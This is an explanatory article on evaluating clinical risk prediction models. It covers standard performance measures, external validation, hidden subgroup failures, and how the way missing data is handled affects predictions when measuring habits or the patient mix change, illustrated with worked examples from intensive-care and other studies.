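# Evaluating clinical prediction models under missing data and sudden shifts in patient characteristics

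## Clinical prediction models and the standard way to evaluate them

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses recorded data to estimate a patient's risk of a present or future condition. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a disease is already present, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death in hospital. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives two widely used examples, QRISK, which estimates future cardiovascular risk, and EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death shortly after heart surgery. Older models are mostly regression equations with few inputs. Many newer ones are neural networks or large collections of decision trees that use hundreds or thousands of measurements from an electronic health record.

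Researchers develop many such models. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. They add that very few models of any kind reach routine use, often because nobody has evaluated them fairly in the relevant patients. The usual evaluation runs a finished model on patients who were not in its training data and reports its average performance. A model with a good average can still make bad errors on patients who have missing inputs, suddenly get worse, or belong to a group unlike the training patients. In a stress test, the tester looks for these errors by deliberately changing the inputs or the patient mix and recording how the model's predictions change. The results are hard to interpret without knowing which errors the usual measures detect and which they miss.

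### From vital signs to an alert

*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) presents a public benchmark for predicting death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The benchmark is built from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and has 21,139 stays of at least 48 hours, of which 2,797 (13.2%) ended in death. Its 17 input variables include blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood glucose, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness.

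Pias, Afrose and colleagues trained several models on this benchmark in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, using a typical pipeline. The software first arranges the readings on an hourly grid. If a variable has no reading for some hour, the software copies the patient's most recent one, or uses a value from the normal range if there is none yet. Filling in a missing input with an estimated value is called imputation. A breathing rate that nobody recorded in the first hours is therefore entered as normal, and only the mask, an accompanying set of yes/no entries, marks it as imputed. After rescaling and coding, each patient is a matrix of 76 rows and 48 columns, with one column per hour.

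A neural network takes the columns and outputs a number between 0 and 1. (One of the networks, a small recurrent design called an LSTM, has 7,569 adjustable parameters.) This raw score is not a reliable probability, so Pias and colleagues used a separate set of patients to fit a correction curve that maps raw scores to the death rates at those scores. The system then warns staff if the corrected risk is above a set value, called the alert threshold. Their threshold was 0.22, so a patient at 0.31 would set off a warning.

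This benchmark yields one prediction per stay, at hour 48, but a ward alarm needs a new prediction every hour or so. Harutyunyan and colleagues defined a separate task for that, in which the model predicts each hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. Only 2.06% of the hourly records are positive, so this outcome is much rarer than the one predicted at hour 48.

### What the standard measures calculate

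A threshold sorts patients with and without the condition into four groups, and several performance measures are ratios of the four counts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of 894 women who had an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 434. The ADNEX model estimated the probability of malignancy before surgery. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, 414 with a malignant tumour (true positives) and 164 with a benign one (false positives). Among the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 a malignant one (false negatives).

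Sensitivity = true positives ÷ all patients with the outcome = 414 ÷ 434 = 0.95

Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged patients = 414 ÷ 578 = 0.72

Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged tumours that are malignant. Precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 5% of the women had had cancer, and sensitivity and the share of benign tumours flagged had stayed the same, precision would have been about 0.12.

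AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it:

AUROC = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the AUROC also equals the share of survivors with a lower score than a patient who died, averaged over all the patients who died. If three patients died and they outrank 90%, 80% and 40% of the survivors, the AUROC is 0.70. Only the order of the scores matters. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although no woman would then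 reach the 10% threshold.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, averages precision in a similar way (recall is another name for sensitivity). Set the threshold at the score of each patient with the outcome in turn, calculate the precision there, and take the mean:

AUPRC ≈ sum of the precisions at those scores ÷ number of patients with the outcome

A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's frequency, which is 0.13 in the 48-hour benchmark and 0.02 in the hourly one, so AUPRC values from different datasets are not comparable. McDermott and colleagues show that a rare outcome is not a good reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC, although many papers do so. Correcting the order of two adjacent patients raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. This makes AUPRC a poor fit for a hospital alarm, where the dangerous mistakes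 are low scores for dying patients.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome. The crudest check compares totals:

Observed-to-expected ratio = number of outcomes ÷ sum of the predicted risks

For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23. The model's risks added up to about 353 malignancies, but there were 434, so it underestimated risk on average in these women. The totals can agree even when individual risks are wrong. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* with a model of death after a heart attack. Its ratio was 1.01, close to ideal, yet it overestimated risk for patients to whom it gave more than 20%. Both groups of statisticians therefore want a calibration plot, with predicted risk on one axis and observed frequency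 on the other, as well as a summary number.

None of these measures settles whether using a model leads to better decisions. Net benefit attempts that by charging the model for its false alarms at a rate that the threshold *t* implies:

Net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients. A surgeon who operates extensively at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive and is subtracted. The net benefit of ADNEX is 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44. Giving all 894 women the extensive operation would have a net benefit of 0.43, and giving it to none would have a net benefit of 0. The model's advantage over operating extensively on everyone is about 0.014, equivalent to finding 14 more malignancies per 1,000 women with no increase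 in unnecessary extensive surgery. This advantage is more modest than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the threshold of 0.22, which implies that one correct warning is worth about three and a half false alarms (0.78 ÷ 0.22). Pias and colleagues chose it by searching for good values of F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, and balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this kind of search and want the threshold to be based on the medical consequences of each error. A threshold of 0.22 looks too high if a false alarm only takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time at the bedside, but it may be too low if a false alarm leads to invasive treatment.

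Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting at least AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list. Practice falls well short of this minimum. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery, only 9 of 45 studies explicitly analyzed calibration.

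### Training, validation and test data

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their patients into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set for other choices, such as when to stop training, how to correct the raw scores and where to put the threshold. They keep the test set aside until the end. Pias and colleagues split the intensive-care patients 70%, 15% and 15%. The separation matters because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Collins and colleagues show this with a model of death after injury, whose AUROC in a very large sample was 0.815. When they repeatedly fitted the model to small samples and evaluated it on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1.

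"Validation" causes confusion because medical statisticians use it in a second sense, for any evaluation of a model's performance. Collins and colleagues complain that the word suggests the model has been approved. They also generally advise against splitting a dataset randomly into training and test sets. In a small dataset this wastes data, and in a large one the two sets are so similar that the test adds little information. External validation is a stronger check. Riley and colleagues define it as evaluating the model, exactly as originally specified, on a different but relevant dataset. The model is frozen, meaning that it is not retrained or adjusted.

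Most of this work draws on a few public datasets:

- MIMIC holds intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and its current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022.
- eICU holds intensive-care stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
- SEER is a US cancer registry programme, from which researchers build models of five-year survival.
- PhysioNet 2019 is a challenge dataset for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with hourly records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems.

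One of the two hospital systems in PhysioNet 2019 is Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied the MIMIC data, so a model trained on MIMIC and tested on PhysioNet 2019 is tested partly on data from the same hospital.

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, followed nearly the full sequence for a 48-hour mortality model. They used MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2016 for training (14,172 stays), validation (3,037) and testing (3,038), then applied the frozen model to later MIMIC-IV patients and to 54,696 stays in eICU. AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.900 in all the MIMIC-IV test sets and 0.809 in eICU, where calibration also needed correction. The paper replaces an earlier version whose inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves. Testing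 on data from the same database does not reveal this leak, because the test set contains it too.

Such falls are common but vary widely in size. For a broader intensive-care model, *TWICE* (2026) reports a mean AUROC over 17 prediction tasks of 0.830 in the model's home hospital system, 0.737 in MIMIC-IV and 0.763 in eICU. The strongest conventional model in the comparison fell from 0.829 to 0.741 in MIMIC-IV and 0.734 in eICU, so much of the loss probably comes from differences between the databases. Among the surgical models in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, one fell from 0.78 to 0.60 in external validation and another only from 0.738 to 0.730. Only 15 of the 45 studies included a strict test on later patients, on patients from another centre or by independent investigators.

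### How an average hides a failure

External validation tests a model on different patients but still reports its average performance across them, which can hide failures in a small group. Suppose that 1,000 patients in a test set die, and 20 of them have a very slow breathing rate, a sign that breathing may be about to stop. If the model scores those 20 below every survivor but has an AUROC of 0.86 when the other 980 are compared with the survivors, its overall AUROC is still about 0.84.

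Because AUROC is an average over the patients who died, the total follows directly:

0.98 × 0.86 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.843

The complete failure lowers the overall AUROC by 0.017. In general, the loss is the subgroup's share of the deaths multiplied by the gap between its AUROC and everyone else's, so a rare subgroup can never lower the overall figure much. Uddin and colleagues' model lost four or five times as much when it was moved from MIMIC-IV to eICU. A loss of 0.017 would also fit inside the 95% confidence interval that *TWICE* reports for the difference between its model and the strongest conventional one in MIMIC-IV, which runs from −0.0175 to +0.0082.

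The 20 patients have little effect on other measures either. They make up 2% of the average in AUPRC too, and they can lower sensitivity by at most two percentage points. Their effect on a calibration plot would also be small. At the benchmark's death rate, 1,000 deaths come with about 6,560 survivors. If the plot has ten equal groups, all 20 patients fall in the lowest one, where they raise the observed death rate by 2.6 percentage points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

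Real models have failed in this pattern. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. For patients with a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, it was 0.94, and for patients without one it was 0.77. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the headline figure mostly described patients whose doctors had found the problem. (A weighted average of the two subgroup figures would be 0.91, so they probably do not rest on quite the same comparison images as the overall one.)

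Reporting results by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides, but someone has to know which subgroups matter and label them. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) presents evidence that algorithms can find some of them automatically in medical images. Even then, a subgroup may have too few patients to evaluate reliably. The test set of the 48-hour benchmark has 3,236 stays and therefore around 430 deaths, so a subgroup with 2% of the deaths would have only eight or nine. Evaluators can construct test records instead of waiting for more real ones, as Pias and colleagues did when they found failures on critical vital signs. Averages can also hide differences between models, since two models with nearly the same AUROC may warn about different patients.

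### Why values are missing

Many values are missing from hospital records. In the PhysioNet 2019 data, 71.9% of values are missing, and 25 of the 26 laboratory variables are absent from more than 90% of patient-hours (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026, *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*). Values are missing because staff order tests only when they think a patient needs them, monitors come loose, and some tests make sense only for certain patients. Statisticians classify such causes by what the probability of a missing value depends on, and Tsvetanova and colleagues use the three standard categories.

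*Missing completely at random* means that the probability that a value is missing does not depend on any patient data, recorded or unrecorded. For example, if a laboratory analyser breaks down for an afternoon, every patient's potassium result from that afternoon is lost, whatever their condition.

*Missing at random*, a misleading name, means that the probability that a value is missing depends only on recorded data. Suppose doctors measure lactate, a marker of poor circulation, mainly in patients with low recorded blood pressure. Lactate is then missing far more often in stable patients, but among patients with the same recorded blood pressure, whether it is missing does not depend on the lactate level.

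*Missing not at random* means that the probability of a value being missing depends on something outside the record, often the value itself. For example, a nurse sees that a patient is breathing comfortably and doesn't count the breaths. The breathing rate is missing because it was normal, and no other entry in the record shows that it was normal.

Imputation from the rest of the record can in principle fill the gaps without bias if values are missing at random, but generally cannot if they are missing not at random, unless further assumptions are made. The recorded data alone are not enough to determine which case applies. Siddappa and colleagues note that sicker patients have different patterns of measurement, and that this fits either mechanism. Both can produce informative missingness, where the absence of a value itself helps predict the patient's risk.

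### Two meanings of a sudden shift

The phrase "sudden shift" can refer to one patient or to a whole population. If a man with pneumonia breathes 18 times a minute at noon and 34 by evening, his condition has changed but the hospital's population has not. A useful model should now give him a higher risk. A model's responsiveness is how much its risk score changes when a patient's condition changes materially.

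The other kind is case-mix shift, a change in the mix of patients to whom a model is applied. For example, a hospital might open a cardiac surgery unit, or an epidemic might fill its beds, and within weeks the model is scoring patients unlike those in its training data. The evaluation should test whether the predicted risks are still accurate for these patients. It should not expect any particular score to rise, because the mix can change without any individual patient getting worse.

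Machine-learning researchers divide population changes further, according to which part of the relation between inputs and outcomes moves:

- Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the risk for any given set of inputs stays the same. The ward admits more people in their eighties, and an 85-year-old with particular vital signs faces the same danger as before.
- Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent, while patients with the outcome look as they always did, and so do patients without it. Sepsis doubles one winter, but septic patients have the same range of symptoms.
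- Under concept shift, the risk for given inputs changes. A new treatment halves the death rate among patients with identical readings.

These changes affect the standard measures differently. A pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC compares patients with and without the outcome regardless of how many are in each group, but it disrupts calibration and changes precision. Covariate shift can lower AUROC even if every predicted risk is correct, because more similar patients are harder to rank. Concept shift makes the model's old risk estimates wrong even if the mix of patients stays the same. Riley and colleagues mention a gradual form of concept shift, in which better care worsens a model's calibration.

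Another possibility is missingness shift, in which the process that determines which values are recorded changes between training and use, as when a hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone. Moving a model between hospitals tends to involve several kinds of shift at once. Uddin and colleagues had to reduce eICU's five-minute vital signs to one reading an hour to match the charting in MIMIC-IV, and the patients, hospitals and years also differed. We cannot tell from the drop in AUROC to 0.809 how much each difference contributed.

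A change within one patient can also overlap with a change in the population. A patient who develops severe hypothermia has deteriorated. If the training set had hardly any hypothermic patients, that patient's record also differs greatly from the training data, and a low risk score could result from the model's poor response to deterioration, the unfamiliar inputs, or both.

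## What a model does when an input is missing

A risk formula needs a value for every input, so its developers have to decide what happens when a patient's record is missing one. They can withhold the prediction, fill in an estimate, or build a model that accepts missing values. The choice changes the risks predicted for individual patients. It also affects how well the model performs when a hospital changes what it measures, because some methods treat a missing value as evidence about the patient.

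### What each method passes to the model

A hypothetical woman on a ward has a heart rate of 118 and low oxygen saturation. A nurse last counted her breathing six hours ago, at 18 breaths a minute. The patient's rate is now 32, but nobody has recorded it.

| Method | What the model receives for her breathing rate |
|---|---|
| Refusal to predict | Nothing, and she gets no risk score |
| Normal-range default | 16, a typical healthy value |
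| Training mean | 20, the average among the training patients |
| Last observation carried forward | 18, her own reading from six hours ago |
| Regression imputation | 26, an estimate from her heart rate, oxygen saturation and other recorded inputs |
| Multiple imputation | Several plausible values, such as 21, 26 and 32, whose risks the software then averages |
| Missingness indicator | A filled-in value, plus an extra input that is 1 when the breathing rate is missing |
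| Pattern submodel | No value, because a separate formula covers patients with the same gaps |
| Built-in handling in a decision tree | No value, because the tree has a branch for patients with this gap |

A model that gives no score when an input is missing avoids bad guesses but leaves many patients without a score. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, note that many current risk models require complete data, which limits their usefulness. In the PhysioNet 2019 records, a model that needed every laboratory test would almost never produce a score. Researchers often also drop incomplete records when developing a model. According to the systematic review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, most studies that mentioned missing data did this, although gaps often depend on how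 ill the patient is and dropping those records can seriously bias a model.

A training mean is easy to apply and can be made slightly more specific to the patient. Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* that QRISK3, the current version of the cardiovascular model, replaces a missing value with the average for the patient's age and sex. Its developers had used multiple imputation to build the model.

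Carrying the last observation forward suits inputs that staff measure often. Digitale and colleagues filled the gaps in the records of 886 children in intensive care, deleted values in 300 different ways and compared six methods of handling the missing values. Carrying the last observation forward came closest to the deleted values, and on average its predictions were about 1.3% better than those of the other imputation methods. The design probably favoured this method, because 18.2% of entries were missing from the original records and the researchers had filled most of them by interpolating between neighbouring readings, which makes a series smoother than a real patient's. The method is also least accurate for patients whose readings have just changed, like the woman in the example.

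Regression imputation uses an equation to predict the missing input from the recorded ones and supplies one value. Multiple imputation draws several values at random from the plausible range, so the result reflects uncertainty about the missing input. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, explain that multiple imputation is awkward to use at the bedside because the usual software does not save the finished imputation model. The hospital would have to add each new patient to the original development data and run the imputation again, whereas regression imputation needs only its stored equations.

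Pattern submodels avoid imputation, but there can be very many of them. Hong and colleagues simulated patients with 15 inputs that could be missing, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. Most would have few or no training patients, and a submodel can't be fitted to a pattern with none. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, describe a compromise that trains each submodel on every patient who has at least the inputs it requires. This uses far more data, but it discards any information that might lie in the fact that an input is missing.

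A decision tree sorts patients with questions such as "is the breathing rate above 24?" One common approach treats "missing" as another possible answer. The training software then sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch fits the training data better, or splits them off from everyone else. Digitale and colleagues found that such built-in handling performed reasonably well and needed little computing time.

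### How a normal default hides a sick patient

Suppose a logistic regression gives the woman a 10% risk of death at a breathing rate of 16, and each extra breath per minute adds 0.1 to the log-odds of death. Her true rate is 16 breaths higher, so the log-odds should rise by 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about 5:

Odds at 16 breaths = 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11

Odds at 32 breaths = 0.11 × 4.95 = 0.55

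Risk at 32 breaths = 0.55 ÷ 1.55 = 35%

With the normal default, her risk stays at 10%. Pias and colleagues used an alert threshold of 22%, so her true breathing rate would trigger a warning but the default would not. The same formula gives 12% with her last recorded rate and 14% with the training mean. With the regression estimate it gives 23%, just above the threshold, because her other readings are abnormal. A normal default ignores those readings, and it is also a poor guess for hospital patients in general, who are less healthy than the people used to set normal ranges.

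Defaults are even harder to spot for diagnoses and other yes/no inputs. The *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* plans to treat a missing diabetes entry as no diabetes but add a missingness indicator for tests such as cholesterol. Treating a missing diagnosis as "no" is common and often unavoidable. As *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* explains, staff rarely record that they looked for a disease and did not find it, so a patient without the disease and a patient nobody examined for it both have a blank entry.

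The resulting errors can be large. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied 121,329 adults whom a regional healthcare provider had tested for covid-19. Their records listed 40.5% as vaccinated, but public health data indicated that the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report to the hospital. A model trained on these records would learn from an "unvaccinated" group that included many vaccinated people. If the hospital then added a vaccination question to its intake form, the meaning of the input would change suddenly, even if patients' health stayed the same.

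### The best possible prediction with gaps

The ideal prediction from an incomplete record is the outcome rate among patients with the same recorded values and the same gaps:

Optimal prediction = E[Y | X_obs, M]

The prediction E[Y | X_obs, M] is the probability that a patient has the outcome, given the recorded values X_obs and the missingness pattern M, a list showing which inputs are missing. Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise. No other prediction from the same information has a lower mean squared error. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, stress that this prediction is a collection of formulas, one for each missingness pattern, with up to 2ᵈ formulas if each of *d* inputs can be missing.

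The formulas differ partly because the available information differs. If lactate is missing, blood pressure has to stand in for it to some extent and deserves a different weight. The gap can also be evidence in its own right. Rockenschaub and colleagues show this by writing the optimal prediction as an average:

E[Y | X_obs, M] = average of f(X_obs, X_mis), weighted by p(X_mis | X_obs, M)

Here f is the risk if every input were known, and p(X_mis | X_obs, M) is the distribution of the missing values among patients with this record and these gaps. If doctors skip the lactate test when they expect a normal result, low values are more likely among untested patients, and the optimal prediction for them is lower than blood pressure alone would suggest. (The equation assumes that the outcome affects missingness only through the inputs. The definition of the optimal prediction does not need this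 assumption.)

A developer may not want a model to use missing values as evidence. Catoire and colleagues distinguish the risk given the recorded values and the pattern of missing values from the risk given the recorded values alone. Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury after an accident from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury often cannot list their medicines, so a missing answer raises the probability of injury. For the same reason, a patient who does answer has a lower risk than their anticoagulant use alone would imply, so the two risks can differ even when no values are missing.

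Risk is easier to estimate with the pattern of missing values than without it, because the pattern is known for every training patient. Estimating risk without the pattern requires the death rate at each lactate level among all patients, but the data lack lactate levels for those who were not tested. Developers therefore have to assume something about why the values are missing. A model that uses the pattern is usually more accurate while measuring habits stay the same, but a correct estimate made without it remains valid when those habits change.

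Catoire and colleagues compared methods in five simulated scenarios with two inputs, one missing in up to 70% of patients. Pattern submodels and multiple imputation with indicators came very close to the best pattern-based prediction in all five. Multiple imputation without indicators did so only in the two scenarios where whether the input was missing carried no information about the outcome. In two of the other three, it missed both targets.

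Even crude imputation can work in theory. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof by Le Morvan and others that almost any fixed rule for filling gaps leads to the optimal prediction, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The model can learn to recognize the filled-in records and give them their own risk. This is less reassuring when gaps are filled with a normal value. Breathing rates are whole numbers, so an imputed 16 is identical to a measured 16 unless the model also receives an indicator that the value was missing.

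### What survives a change in measurement

Zhou and colleagues proved that the optimal predictor can remain optimal after a missingness shift. Their result assumes that the model knows which values are missing, and that values go missing either purely at random or for reasons that depend only on inputs that are always recorded. Rockenschaub and colleagues extended this result to any missingness that depends only on the recorded data. If that condition holds both before and after the shift, the formula for each pattern of missing values remains optimal, however much the frequency of each pattern changes.

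The proof rests on a cancellation. By Bayes' rule:

p(X_mis | X_obs, M) = p(X_mis | X_obs) × p(M | X_obs, X_mis) ÷ p(M | X_obs)

If missingness depends only on the recorded data, p(M | X_obs, X_mis) equals p(M | X_obs) and the two cancel. This leaves p(X_mis | X_obs), which describes the patients and does not depend on measuring habits. If missingness also depends on the unrecorded values, the terms do not cancel, and a change in measuring habits generally changes the optimal prediction.

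The theorem assumes that the patients, and the relation between their full data and their outcomes, stay the same, so it does not cover case-mix shift or a new treatment. Even when this holds, the model's performance may differ after the change. A model may predict less well for patients without a lactate result, and if there are suddenly more of them, its average error rises even though every formula is still the best available.

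An indicator of which values are missing is also essential. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which two columns hold the same measurement and the software stores gaps as zero. The left column is nearly always blank at the first hospital, and the right column is nearly always blank at the second. A linear model trained at the first hospital puts all its weight on the right column, so at the second it receives almost nothing but zeros and does no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone. The gaps are completely random at both hospitals, but the model receives the same input for a gap as for a true zero. In another of their examples, the original model does far worse than predicting the average.

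### The broken lactate analyser

Suppose a hospital measures lactate in the 30% of its patients who look unwell to staff in ways the record does not capture. Of these patients, 20% die, compared with 4% of the other 70%. A model whose only input is whether lactate was measured correctly predicts a 20% risk of death for the first group and 4% for the second.

Then the analyser breaks and nobody is measured. The patients are no healthier than before, so their average risk is still:

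0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 4% = 8.8%

The model now predicts 4% for everyone. Among 1,000 patients it predicts 40 deaths, but 88 occur, an observed-to-expected ratio of 2.2. For the 300 whom staff would have tested, the prediction is a fifth of the true risk. AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50 because every patient has the same score.

After the breakdown, missingness no longer depends on anything about the patient, but the theorem still does not apply because the earlier gaps depended on a bedside impression that nobody recorded. The optimal prediction for a patient without a lactate result has therefore risen from 4% to 8.8%. A real model would have other inputs, which would reduce the error to the extent that they captured what the staff had noticed. If the hospital instead began to measure everyone, the model in this example would predict 20% for all of them, more than twice the true average.

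Now suppose that staff decide whom to test from recorded blood pressure. It is low in 30% of patients, and 20% of these patients die whether or not anyone measures their lactate, compared with 4% of the others. Staff test a random 90% of the patients with low blood pressure and nobody else, so missingness depends only on recorded data. A model that receives blood pressure and the indicator can learn that patients with low blood pressure and no lactate result have a 20% risk of death. When the analyser breaks, the model's predictions still average 8.8%, which matches the true death rate.

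A real model might fail even here. Only 30 of every 1,000 training patients have low blood pressure and no lactate result, and about six of those 30 die. A small decision tree might split patients only by the indicator and predict a 4.7% risk of death for everyone without a result, because most of them have normal blood pressure. The tree would lose little accuracy by doing this before the breakdown, but it would fail badly afterward. If staff had tested every patient with low blood pressure, the training data would contain no patients with low blood pressure and a missing result, so the model would have to extrapolate.

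The theorem therefore guarantees only that the correct prediction stays the same. A model trained on limited data may still not have learned it, especially for missing-data patterns that were rare in training and become common later. Imputation has a similar weakness, since its equations may be poor if half the values they depend on are missing.

### How using a model changes what clinicians measure

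Analysers rarely break, but measuring habits often change, for instance when a test becomes cheaper, a guideline is revised or management introduces a new form. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that starts to require nurses to tick a box for every routine check. The presence or absence of an entry then reflects the rule, whereas before it may have reflected how worried the nurse was.

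Groenwold (2020) argues in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* that the prediction model can cause such a change. A general practitioner who thinks a patient has a low cardiovascular risk may not order a cholesterol test. The missing result is then informative, because patients without a result tend to do better than patients with one, whatever it shows. Groenwold also cites a study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber in which the time when a doctor requested a test often predicted death within three years better than the result did.

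If developers build this pattern into a model and doctors learn that cholesterol affects the score, they may start ordering the test for patients they would not have tested before. A missing result then no longer identifies a patient whom doctors considered healthy, but the model still assigns that patient a lower risk. Groenwold expects this mainly with score charts, which list their inputs. If the model runs inside the record system and only flags high-risk patients, staff may not know which inputs it uses and may keep ordering tests as before.

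Groenwold measured the possible damage with 20,000 synthetic patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. One input was missing in half of them, mostly those at lower risk. The missingness also depended on a second risk factor that nobody ever recorded. A logistic regression used the recorded input, with gaps set to zero, and a missingness indicator. Groenwold then applied the frozen model to 20,000 new patients under four measuring habits:

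| Measurement in the new patients | AUROC | Average predicted risk minus true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as before | 0.699 | −0.4 percentage points |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | +10.4 percentage points |
| A random half measured | 0.541 | −2.4 percentage points |
| Nobody measured | 0.500 | −15.1 percentage points |

When recording habits stayed the same, the model outperformed one built and tested on complete data (AUROC 0.663), because the gaps held information about the unrecorded risk factor. Once the habits changed, the same indicator made the model's predictions worse. The last row is close to the lactate example. The failure in the row above it is harder to notice in practice, because the average prediction is nearly right even though the ranking has become little better than chance.

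Multiple imputation without an indicator kept an AUROC of 0.663 when the input was measured in a random half of patients, but this figure is probably too high. Groenwold's imputation used the outcome as well as the input, apparently even for new patients. In practice, nobody knows the outcome when a patient needs a prediction. Without the outcome, nothing would distinguish the unmeasured patients from one another, and the AUROC would be lower.

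### Which methods held up in experiments

Sisk and colleagues ran a much larger simulation of indicators, with 864 combinations of settings and 200 repetitions of each. Every repetition had 10,000 patients, split evenly between development and validation. The outcome occurred in 10% of patients, and one of the two inputs was missing in 10% to 75% of them. Regression imputation and multiple imputation performed about equally well if both stages left the outcome out of the imputation. Multiple imputation was more stable across the settings, and regression imputation failed badly when its equations included the outcome.

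Adding an indicator usually made little difference, and it did no harm when values were missing completely at random or missing at random. It helped most when missingness depended on the outcome and future patients would have the same kind of gaps. In that case, the model outperformed one with complete data. But the indicator was harmful when missingness depended on the outcome in development and future patients had complete records. Patients with the outcome had been more likely to have a gap, so the model assigned lower risk to complete records and underestimated the average risk. Sisk and colleagues assumed that the reasons for missingness never changed, but this combination is a missingness shift, from informative gaps to none. Their general advice in favour of indicators is safe only where measurement practices are stable.

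Rockenschaub and colleagues tested such shifts directly. They simulated 50 inputs and a continuous outcome, trained models on 100,000 records with half the values missing, and tested them on new records with 25% missing or none. They compared several kinds of imputation, each followed by a neural network, with two networks that handle gaps internally: NeuMiss, an existing design, and NeuMISE, their own modification of it. Nearly all the methods came close to the optimal prediction when the missingness stayed the same. The differences appeared after a shift:

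- **Fewer gaps, with missingness dependent only on recorded data.** The optimal predictor did not change, as the theorem requires, but the trained models still lost accuracy. NeuMISE stayed closest to the optimum. Multiple imputation was generally a little more robust than single imputation with an indicator.
- **Fewer gaps, with missingness dependent on the hidden values.** The old optimal predictor was no longer exactly right, though its error rose only slightly, and hardly at all when the inputs were strongly correlated. Single imputation with an indicator did particularly badly when they were weakly correlated.
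- **No gaps at all.** NeuMISE did best here too. NeuMiss was repeatedly worse than predicting the average outcome for everyone, probably because it had seen few or no complete records in training.
- **More gaps, from 25% to 50%.** The order changed. Multiple imputation and single imputation with an indicator did better than when trained directly on data with 50% missing, perhaps because the fuller data gave them better imputation equations. NeuMISE became less stable.
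- **Missingness dependent on the outcome.** Single imputation with an indicator and NeuMiss beat even the best complete-data model before the shift. Afterwards they were often worse than predicting the average. Multiple imputation that used the outcome during training was among the worst methods before the shift, but it kept the same performance after it.

The last result is the most useful for choosing a model, because a developer who compared these methods on ordinary held-out patients would pick the ones that later failed. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because all the outcomes were simulated with a single formula and the researchers had developed the method that was most robust in several tests. The ranking also changed when they repeated the experiment with real inputs from US birth records and a simulated outcome, and single imputation with an indicator became the least robust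 method.

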